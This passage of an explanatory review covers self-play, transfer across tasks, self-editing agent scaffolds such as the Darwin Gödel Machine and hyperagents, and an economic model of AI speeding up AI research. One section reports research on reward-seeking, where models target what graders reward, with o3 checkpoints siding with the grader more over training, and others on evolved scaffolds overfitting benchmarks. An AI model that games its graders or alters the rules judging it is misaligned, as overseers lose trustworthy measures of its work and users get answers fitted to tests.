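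DeepMind's next agent of this kind, AdA, also trained on a huge range of generated tasks, with several trials at each. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA and human players attempted 30 new tasks that people had written by hand. Both improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the humans, especially in the early trials. Extra trials helped it on over 80 per cent of the task set. AdA's parameters stayed fixed during these tests, so it relied on its memory of earlier trials. Training had taught it a way of learning quickly, which is more general than any particular strategy. But AdA could use this skill only to solve tasks, not to change the training process its designers had built.

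### Worlds generated by a model

With later systems, people have to build less. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent that follows instructions, converses and acts in many 3D virtual worlds. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), it can also act in photorealistic environments it has never seen, generated by another model, Genie 3, and then improve in them using only experience it has produced itself.

Generating worlds removes one of XLand's limits, because nobody has to program each one. But generated worlds lack the exact simulator and the built-in rule for judging success that helped self-play in Go. The evidence for transfer is also limited. SIMA 2's existing skills carried over to new worlds, but getting better in a world by practising there does not show that the practice helps anywhere else. The agent's short memory also restricts it, since it has to respond quickly. The researchers hope that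 self-improvement will eventually help physical robots, but so far that is only a suggestion.

*RLAnything* (2026) describes a system that trains an agent along with the reward model that scores it and the environment that supplies its tasks. The experiments included OSWorld, where an agent operates a computer desktop, and ALFWorld, where it does household tasks described in text. Training levelled off at a higher point when the reward model and environment adapted along with the agent. Adapting the environment also improved the reward model. The agent did substantially better on tasks outside its training range too. This suggests that varied practice also helps with unpractised tasks, but people still chose the environments.

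### From simple games to mathematics

Language models allow a more direct test of transfer between domains, because the same network can play a game and answer a mathematics question in text. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The only reward was the result of the game. Training lasted 400 steps with 128 samples each and included no mathematics problems.

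They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
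| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, but imitation alone produced more than half of the gain in both Qwen base models. Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on self-play.

The choice of opponent also mattered. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse. This is a useful control because other researchers had found that spurious rewards can sometimes improve a model by reinforcing helpful habits it already has. Training against a fixed language model, Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first but levelled off. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, while in self-play its win rate against a recent version of itself stayed near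 50 per cent.

Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting a fixed opponent instead of continuing to learn. But the win rate would also rise if the model were getting better at the games, so it isn't enough to tell which happened. The lower benchmark scores of the model trained against Gemini are better evidence that self-play was more useful practice.

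### What carried over

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for three habits of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the self-play model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. It looked for patterns in 35 per cent of games and 45 per cent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions, which makes sense, because most mathematics problems don't involve a gamble.

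Habits such as case analysis could explain the transfer. A poker player who works out what happens after a fold and after a call is using the same method as someone who tries n = 0, n = 1 and n = 2 in an equation. But case analysis is common in mathematics anyway, so finding it about as often in math solutions as in games does not show that the games taught it.

The benefit of self-play to other tasks seems to depend on the model continuing to reason in words, which simple games don't always require. Liu and colleagues corrected for the advantage one side can have in a game, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. They kept a running average of the rewards for each game and side, and trained on the difference between the actual reward and that average. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its move, such as "bet". Its average on general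 reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent, whereas with the correction it rose from 40 to 47.

Most of the improvement probably came from better use of existing skills. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4B model's average to 43.4 per cent, achieving about nine-tenths of the gain from training on all three games. Kuhn poker involves very few decisions, so it can teach a model little new mathematics. But it can reward a habit of reasoning carefully before answering, which helps the model use the mathematics it learned from human text.

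The differences between models also suggest that self-play may not be teaching new mathematical skills. The three base models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had that tuning, gained 2.0, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4. If self-play were teaching new skills, the two already tuned models might have gained more, although two models are a small sample.

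Liu and colleagues also tested the models against Gemini-2.0-Flash in six games, three of which were not used in training. The base model won 18.7 per cent of games on average, and the version trained by self-play on the other three won 59.5 per cent. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model without this self-play won 57.6 per cent. On the three unfamiliar games alone, the self-play model had a larger lead, winning 71.8 per cent to the instruction-tuned model's 66.1.

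In one of those games, Pig Dice, the base model is a misleading baseline. It won 0.2 per cent of the time, while a copy trained only on tic-tac-toe won 97.6 per cent. Tic-tac-toe teaches nothing about dice, so the base model was probably failing to make usable moves. A negotiation specialist won 98.6 per cent of its Pig Dice games against Gemini but only 1.1 per cent against the other specialists, another reason not to treat high win rates in this game as evidence of skill.

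Other language-model systems also show some transfer between related subjects. Practising on short Python programs improved Absolute Zero's mathematics more than its programming, while R-Diverse practised mathematics and improved less in other subjects than in mathematics itself. These subjects all require careful step-by-step reasoning, so transfer between them is weak evidence of transfer to tasks that depend on facts, taste or other people's behaviour.

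### Choosing better among familiar answers

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that after 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a model was more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but no more likely to solve it within many, which is the usual sign of sharpening.

In the same study, training with correct verdicts moved probability towards right answers without strengthening the wrong answers the model had favoured, whereas training on majority votes locked the model into its earlier answers. A reliable verifier can therefore help a model choose better among answers it could already produce, even when its first choice was wrong. In such cases, simply making the model more confident in its first choice would reduce its accuracy. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, the right one 30 per cent and another wrong one 20 per cent.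 Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them gives about 66, 24 and 11 per cent, so the right answer becomes less likely.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) offers some evidence against the idea that training simply concentrates probability on the reference solutions. It used GRPO to train models to write programs that combine several operations. The reference solutions became less likely in all nine comparisons, and the drop tended to be larger where pass@k improved more.

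This rules out only one kind of sharpening. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, and the models may have come to favour other correct solutions that they could already write. Each piece of a reference solution also became only slightly less likely, by at most about 6 per cent on average. The result is consistent with the models learning new combinations, but it doesn't show that they could write programs after training that they couldn't write before.

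### Human examples still widen the range

A language-model proposer tends to write familiar kinds of tasks, though in principle it could write practice tasks in every subject. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 queries each, with or without human examples to start from. They measured the variety of the queries with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains.

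Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 generated the most varied queries, scoring 12.0 and 11.1 for variety. A pool of 175 example tasks scored 20.0. When the prompts drew on the whole pool, the generated queries scored 29.1. The models could produce more varied queries than the examples, but they needed the examples to do so. Varied queries don't guarantee that a model will learn something useful from each kind.

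Yu and colleagues also surveyed research and found it concentrated in areas where a program can check the answers, such as code and mathematics. They think current methods generalise poorly to open-ended work such as creative writing and scientific discovery. This partly reflects a gap in the evidence, because researchers have run few long experiments on such work. Some obstacles are practical, though. For example, a proposer of scientific hypotheses may get no feedback on whether a task was useful until long after the solver has attempted it.

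### The breadth of general models in 2026

The leading general models have a much wider range than any of these experimental systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. Nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent, and a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute on average. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), too few to diminish the achievement much.

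Earlier in the year, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved problems in fields including group theory, quantum complexity and lattice cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean so a computer could check it.

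General-purpose models can contribute to laboratory work as well as to mathematical proofs. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, and that about 11 per cent of the designs had bound their targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. It is hard to judge from the 11 per cent figure how good the general models are without a success rate for specialised tools on the same targets.

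None of this shows that self-play produced the models' breadth, because their training is not public. The breadth could come from human writing on all these subjects, reinforcement learning on problems that people collected, problems that models wrote for themselves, or a mixture. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train its earlier model o3, but that may not have involved self-play.

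If a model has practised group theory, cryptography and protein design separately, its success in all three doesn't show that practice in one helped with another. A test for this would be to leave one field out of the practice problems and check whether the model still improved in it. Only the companies that build the largest models can run that test on them.

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that outside researchers have objected to this secrecy. An independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI and other laboratories asked these laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and compute behind each result. That information would show how much work went into a proof, but not what the model had practised beforehand.

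### Strategies that work in every environment

Varied training may also spread strategies that its designers don't want. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that. On a programming task, for example, the model might focus on what the tests check instead of what the user needs.

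Variety could have this effect because it limits how much practice a narrow trick gets. If a model makes 10,000 attempts in one environment, it can practice a trick that works only there in all of them. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, it can practice each such trick in at most 100 attempts, but it can still practice a strategy that works everywhere in all 10,000.

*Physics of RL* explores the idea with an earlier toy model, in which each attempt at a task uses either reward-seeking or a local skill. Both improve with practice, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. Reward-seeking can start out rare and still take over if there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship is a nearly straight line on a log-log plot.

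The two main assumptions behind the result are that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as local skills do. The model also treats reward-seeking and local skills as entirely separate, so getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help a reward-seeker. The post describes this separation as unrealistic and recommends small, controlled experiments to measure how skills transfer.

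Like reward-seeking, useful skills may carry over because they work in many environments. A commenter on the post gives the example of arithmetic. Varied self-play could therefore give a model the general reasoning ability that AlphaZero lacked, but variety alone doesn't determine whether the model learns to reason well or to please graders. Reward-seeking would also complicate tests of transfer, because a model good at guessing what graders want may score well in an unfamiliar subject without having learned much about it.

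In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking in four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the same test on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Neither experiment changed the variety of training tasks while keeping compute fixed, so neither directly tests the prediction.

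## Can an agent keep improving the system that improves it?

Programming is an unusual case of transfer because AI agents are programs. An agent that gets better at editing other people's code may also get better at editing its own, and the improved version can then make the next edits. Such an agent would itself run the method loop, which people ran for AlphaGo Zero.

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that even a sensible change, such as a new testing tool, may make the model that uses it perform worse. Their system makes each change first and then measures whether it helped.

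### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits an agent's scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools around a language model that make it an agent. The model itself never changes. The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Each agent's weight in the draw is 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.05 if it has nine. The second figure is about the same as for an untried agent that solves only 20 per cent.
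2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it passes that check, 50 more. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

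After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to view a file by line numbers and replace single passages. They had also begun to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

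### What the archive and self-modification added

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of the system. The Polyglot figures in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive kept, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
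| No archive, the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the gain, but it also forced the system to build on its latest edit even when that edit had made the agent worse. The version that always edited its best agent avoided this problem and achieved about two-thirds of the full gain. The remaining third, 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, is a better estimate of how much the system gained from editing a variety of agents.

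So diversity helps here as it does in games, but for a different reason. In games, a population of agents prevents cycles, which can't arise when a fixed benchmark gives each agent a single score. Here, the archive lets the search continue from agents that look like failures. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, an edit lowered the score before later edits raised it to a new high. A system that always edited the best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

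Letting improved agents do the editing added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Most of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench didn't depend on recursion, since the agents gained 19 points even when the original agent did all the editing and never improved as an editor.

The two runs also differed in spending. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the run with a fixed editor about $10,000, so the full system gained roughly 1.4 points per $1,000 and the fixed editor 1.9. The first points are usually the easiest to gain, though, and the fixed editor's progress had already tapered off, so another $12,000 might have raised its score very little.

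Some of the improvements carried over to other models and tasks. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the starting score on Polyglot, to 28.9 per cent. But the scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one point each. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count these small gains as evidence that the improvements generalise, but they are too small to support much.

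### Better ways to choose and make edits

An agent that programs well doesn't necessarily produce descendants that do, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 10 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 24 of 40. A scores higher on its own, but B's clade has solved 56 per cent of its tasks and A's 30 per cent, so B is more likely to be the next parent. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it from a limited number of tests.

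*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept this way of choosing parents and gave the editor more evidence. Earlier systems usually showed the editor one failure at a time. In this one, the editor can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If one failure involved five parts of the scaffold and another involved only two of those five, the fault is probably in one of those two.

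Changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. With the same scaffold, the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 96.9 per cent. The gain of 42.5 points is much larger than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 16.5, but the two runs used very different models, so the new editing methods can't explain the whole difference. People designed those methods and came up with the idea of making comparisons, which the system could use to write better edits.

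### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Unlike these systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has produced something that helped to train the model behind it. AlphaEvolve has Gemini models rewrite programs, scores the results automatically and keeps the best. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a page on Philipp Schmid's website, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also sped up a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) in Gemini's training by 23 per cent.

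How much the faster kernel shortens training depends on the share of training time the kernel takes. If it took 5 per cent, a 23 per cent speed-up would shorten training by about 1 per cent. Faster training doesn't make the resulting model better at finding the next speed-up, unless the developers use the time saved to train a stronger model. The kernel resembles Yudkowsky's compiler, which gets faster once when run on its own code. A long series of such discoveries could add up to a lot, but each one requires a new search, and the easiest savings will probably be found first.

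The same page describes an automated search that changed the training code of nanochat, a small language-model project. The search ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that still worked when transferred. Together, these changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11 per cent.

### What a fixed benchmark measures

A fixed benchmark can measure only so much improvement. An agent that scores 93.3 per cent on Polyglot can gain at most 6.7 points, however much better it becomes at programming. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not select agents with perfect scores as parents, because their scores cannot rise any further.

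Scores are also noisy. An agent that can solve half of all possible tasks will typically score about 6 points above or below 50 per cent on a sample of 60. Picking the highest scorer from dozens of agents therefore favours lucky ones. This may partly explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50-task sample but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the sample wasn't obviously easier. The gap could also be partly due to overfitting, in which edits suit the sampled tasks better than programming in general.

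*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of overfitting by dividing each gain from an evolved scaffold, or harness, into three parts. Suppose an evolved scaffold raises a score from 40 to 70 per cent. If the original scaffold reaches 45 with the same compute, extra compute explains 5 points. If the new scaffold falls to 55 with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled, overfitting explains 15. The remaining 10 points are an upper limit on real improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

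In 21 experiments with statistically significant gains, overfitting explained 54 per cent of the gain on average and extra compute 14 per cent, leaving at most about a third for other causes. In the most extreme cases, the scaffolds evolved for two small models completed every household task in ALFWorld without calling the model. One had grown from 66 lines of code to 503 and included a table of where objects usually are, such as tomatoes on countertops. Strong models can overfit too. When Claude Opus 4.8 edited its own scaffold, it gained 48.6 points on a set of mathematics problems, and overfitting explained the whole gain.

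The results were better on SWE-bench, where between 54 and 100 per cent of the improvement survived both checks in the five experiments with significant gains. But in two of the five, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on tasks held back from the search. Ding and colleagues did not test the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read its edits and found no hard-coded answers. The system also succeeded with a newer model, so overfitting is unlikely to explain most of its SWE-bench gain.

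### Editing the scaffold or simply trying again

An evolving agent makes many attempts at the same tasks, so it may improve simply because it has more chances. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold evolution with plain repetition on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method had five attempts per task, with access to the test results, and its scores were averaged across three models.

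| Method | Tasks solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|
| Revise the scaffold between attempts | 79.0% |
| Make five independent attempts with the original scaffold | 82.0% |
| Revise the solution between attempts with the original scaffold | 87.1% |

They also evolved scaffolds on 45 of the tasks, used another 10 to choose among them, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after. A test on 34 tasks could miss a small improvement, but a large one would have shown up.

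Scaffold editing worked much better in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players must discover for themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its approach and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its scaffold during play. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools to compare successive screens and track routes, and with these they sometimes solved games that no other method had solved.

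Wang and colleagues think the games suit scaffold editing because they are hard and unfamiliar and give detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, a command line and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. But each scaffold served a single game, so the result shows that agents can build useful tools for a new problem, not that one round of tools makes the next round better.

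### Why the edits may stay shallow

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that models make shallow changes to themselves because they cannot reliably predict the later effects of deeper ones. The argument is based on a review of other work, not an experiment. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits fit this argument fairly well, since line-by-line viewing and repeated attempts are useful but don't change the agent's basic design.

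Testing can replace prediction, but it is slow and expensive. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the system could try only a few dozen changes. A deep redesign may also score badly until several further edits make it work. The archive keeps such an agent available, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine can rate it higher if its descendants do well, but only after someone has paid to create and test them.

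The frozen model sets another limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues theoretically that self-editing has diminishing returns unless the set of possible edits keeps expanding, as it can when an agent adds a new tool. But the paper assumes that for any given model there is a best scaffold it could ever build. If so, once edits stop making new ones possible, performance levels off at or below what that scaffold allows. The assumption is reasonable, though nobody knows how far today's agents are from that level. The model also matters from the start. According to *Dalek* (2026), the average performance of STOP, an early self-editing program, rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

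Another possible limit is that the benchmark measures the wrong skill. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming tasks will also be better at improving agents. *Harness Self-Evolution*, an online guide, describes a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues that found no reliable link between a model's skill at solving tasks and its skill at writing scaffold updates. If that holds generally, choosing parents by their test scores is a poor way to produce agents that are better at improving agents.

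People often have to repair the parts that the agent can't edit. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) reports on 123 rounds in which agents wrote new skills for a robot. People made 113 repairs to the surrounding system, about twice the number of skill-library changes that the agent accepted. Most of the repairs corrected what the agents were told, remembered or earned reward for. The agents had diagnosed several of these faults by declining a task and explaining why, but only people could fix them. Letting agents make such repairs would remove a bottleneck, but it would also let them change the rules used to judge whether they have improved.

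### A test for compounding

If self-modification compounds, later edits should produce larger gains per unit of compute than earlier ones. A chart of the best score so far is a poor test of this, because the score can rise steadily even if the editor never improves. Progress can also slow while the editor is improving, since the last points on a benchmark are often the hardest to gain.

A better test would take copies of the editor from several stages of a run and have each one improve the same simple agent, on the same unfamiliar task and with the same compute. If the editors from rounds 0, 50 and 100 raised the agent's score by 10, 15 and 15 points, that would suggest the editor improved between rounds 0 and 50 but not between rounds 50 and 100. Gains of 10, 15 and 23 points would be evidence of compounding, at least over those 100 rounds.

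Zhang, Zhao and colleagues came close to running this test in *Hyperagents* (2026). In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that decides what to improve is fixed. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that can rewrite both parts. People still set the tasks and the scoring, and in the main experiments they also set the rule for choosing parent agents.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Their accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from zero to 71 per cent. The starting score of zero is misleading, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format and a coin flip would have scored 50 per cent. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59 per cent, and the hyperagents' score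 was not statistically significantly different from that.

The researchers then tested the evolved editors on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each editor and gave it 50 rounds to improve an agent that initially scored zero.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the part that does the task | 10 points |
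| Only the editor | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is the best evidence here that a method loop can work. The editors had improved at improving agents, and the skill carried over to a task they had never seen. They had added a record of which changes helped and a memory for lessons and plans. According to one entry, the latest paper-reviewing agent accepted 94 per cent of papers because the previous change had over-corrected. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent again used the wrong format, and fixing that alone could have raised its score a good deal.

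The experiment compared editors from only two stages, so it can't show whether each improvement made the next one larger. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues got some indication from a longer run, in which the editors kept rewriting themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task. Earlier experience gave some hyperagents a head start, but the others almost caught up, reaching 61 per cent compared with 64. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

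The underlying model probably did not cause the 64 per cent limit, because the best agent reached 70 per cent in a run that started from a human-designed grading program, which scored 67 per cent.

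## Is AI's contribution to AI research compounding?

The self-editing agents could rewrite their scaffolds, but the language model inside them stayed the same. AI companies change the model itself, and their researchers increasingly use existing models to build the next ones. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the pace of progress seems to have roughly doubled since late 2025, and AI assistance may be the main reason. One doubling doesn't prove that the gains are compounding, because that would require each better model to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

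### The research loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI's contribution to AI research as a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The paper measures algorithms by their efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so a new method that matches an old model with a third of the compute triples efficiency. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

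Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. The strength of the whole loop is a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

The return to research takes into account that ideas get harder to find. If research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress steady, the return is 1. If effort must quadruple, the return is one half. The return is λ/(1 − φ), where a 1 per cent increase in effort yields λ per cent more new improvements, and a 1 per cent increase in existing efficiency yields φ per cent more. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research.

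If the product is greater than 1, the loop produces self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs don't grow. If it is less than 1, progress slows down unless those inputs grow. The product plays the same role as the factor k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion therefore has a gap, because even when machines can do all the research themselves, progress will slow down if ideas get harder to find faster than the machines improve.

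### A loop strength of about 0.6

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the three terms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score.

| Term | Basis for the estimate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year | 1 |
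| Effect of capability on research effort | Anthropic staff's own reports of how much Claude helps them | 0.09 per ECI point |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | How ECI scores have risen with training compute | 6.5 |
| Product | | About 0.6 |

The value of 6.5 means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2) to a model's ECI score. This assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more training compute. With a return to research of 1, the product exceeds 1 only if each ECI point raises research productivity by more than about 15 per cent (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research over 15 per cent more productive.

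The estimate of 9 per cent covers a longer period, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, another recent model, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

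At this strength, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points and makes research effort about 1.5 times as large. Keeping up the pace would take twice the effort, so the company has to make up the difference with more staff and compute. If each point raised research effort by 20 per cent, the same 4.5 points would multiply it by about 2.3, and research would speed up without the extra staff and compute.

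The figure of 0.6 could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only the work that staff do, while research also needs experiments. If the true gain were twofold, the loop's strength would be about 0.3. But according to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the gain is plausibly more than twofold, because Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI.

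An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points multiplied staff productivity by 1.25 and the next eight multiplied it by 3.2. The total is still fourfold, but each later point raises productivity by about 16 per cent, enough to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

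A second method, based on spending, makes the threshold look harder to reach. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by γ, a measure of how much a model's quality counts relative to the number of copies running. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI models to reach the threshold, and if γ is 0.15, even the entire budget would fall just short. Companies do not publish this share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it was at most 1 per cent at the start.

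Randomised experiments avoid relying on people's impressions of their own productivity. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, reports one such experiment, in which participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster using one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That would be about 9 per cent per ECI point if the two models were seven points apart, or about 16 per cent if they were four apart. But this was a pilot, and its task was easy to check because anyone can time the script after a change. AI probably helps less with research that is harder to check.

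### Narrow gains and growth spurts

The loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. Models could get better and better at optimising training code while improving only slowly at running a business. Narrow capabilities would then accelerate without economic growth accelerating to match.

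Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mostly in areas where results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics, which are also where self-play works best. Gains could still spread to other areas if, for example, a system built to optimise benchmarks discovered an algorithm that lets models learn new tasks from very little data.

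Even within AI research, models will help with some parts of the work more than others, and this can speed up growth temporarily. For example, a kernel that runs at 50 per cent of the speed the hardware allows can become at most twice as fast, however good the AI that rewrites it. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini was a gain of this kind.

A spurt can also end because the rest of the work has not improved. Suppose training has two stages that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts total compute from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making it a thousand times as efficient still leaves just over 1 unit, so the overall gain never reaches twofold. Progress may look self-sustaining early in such a spurt.

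### Experiments cost compute and verdicts come late

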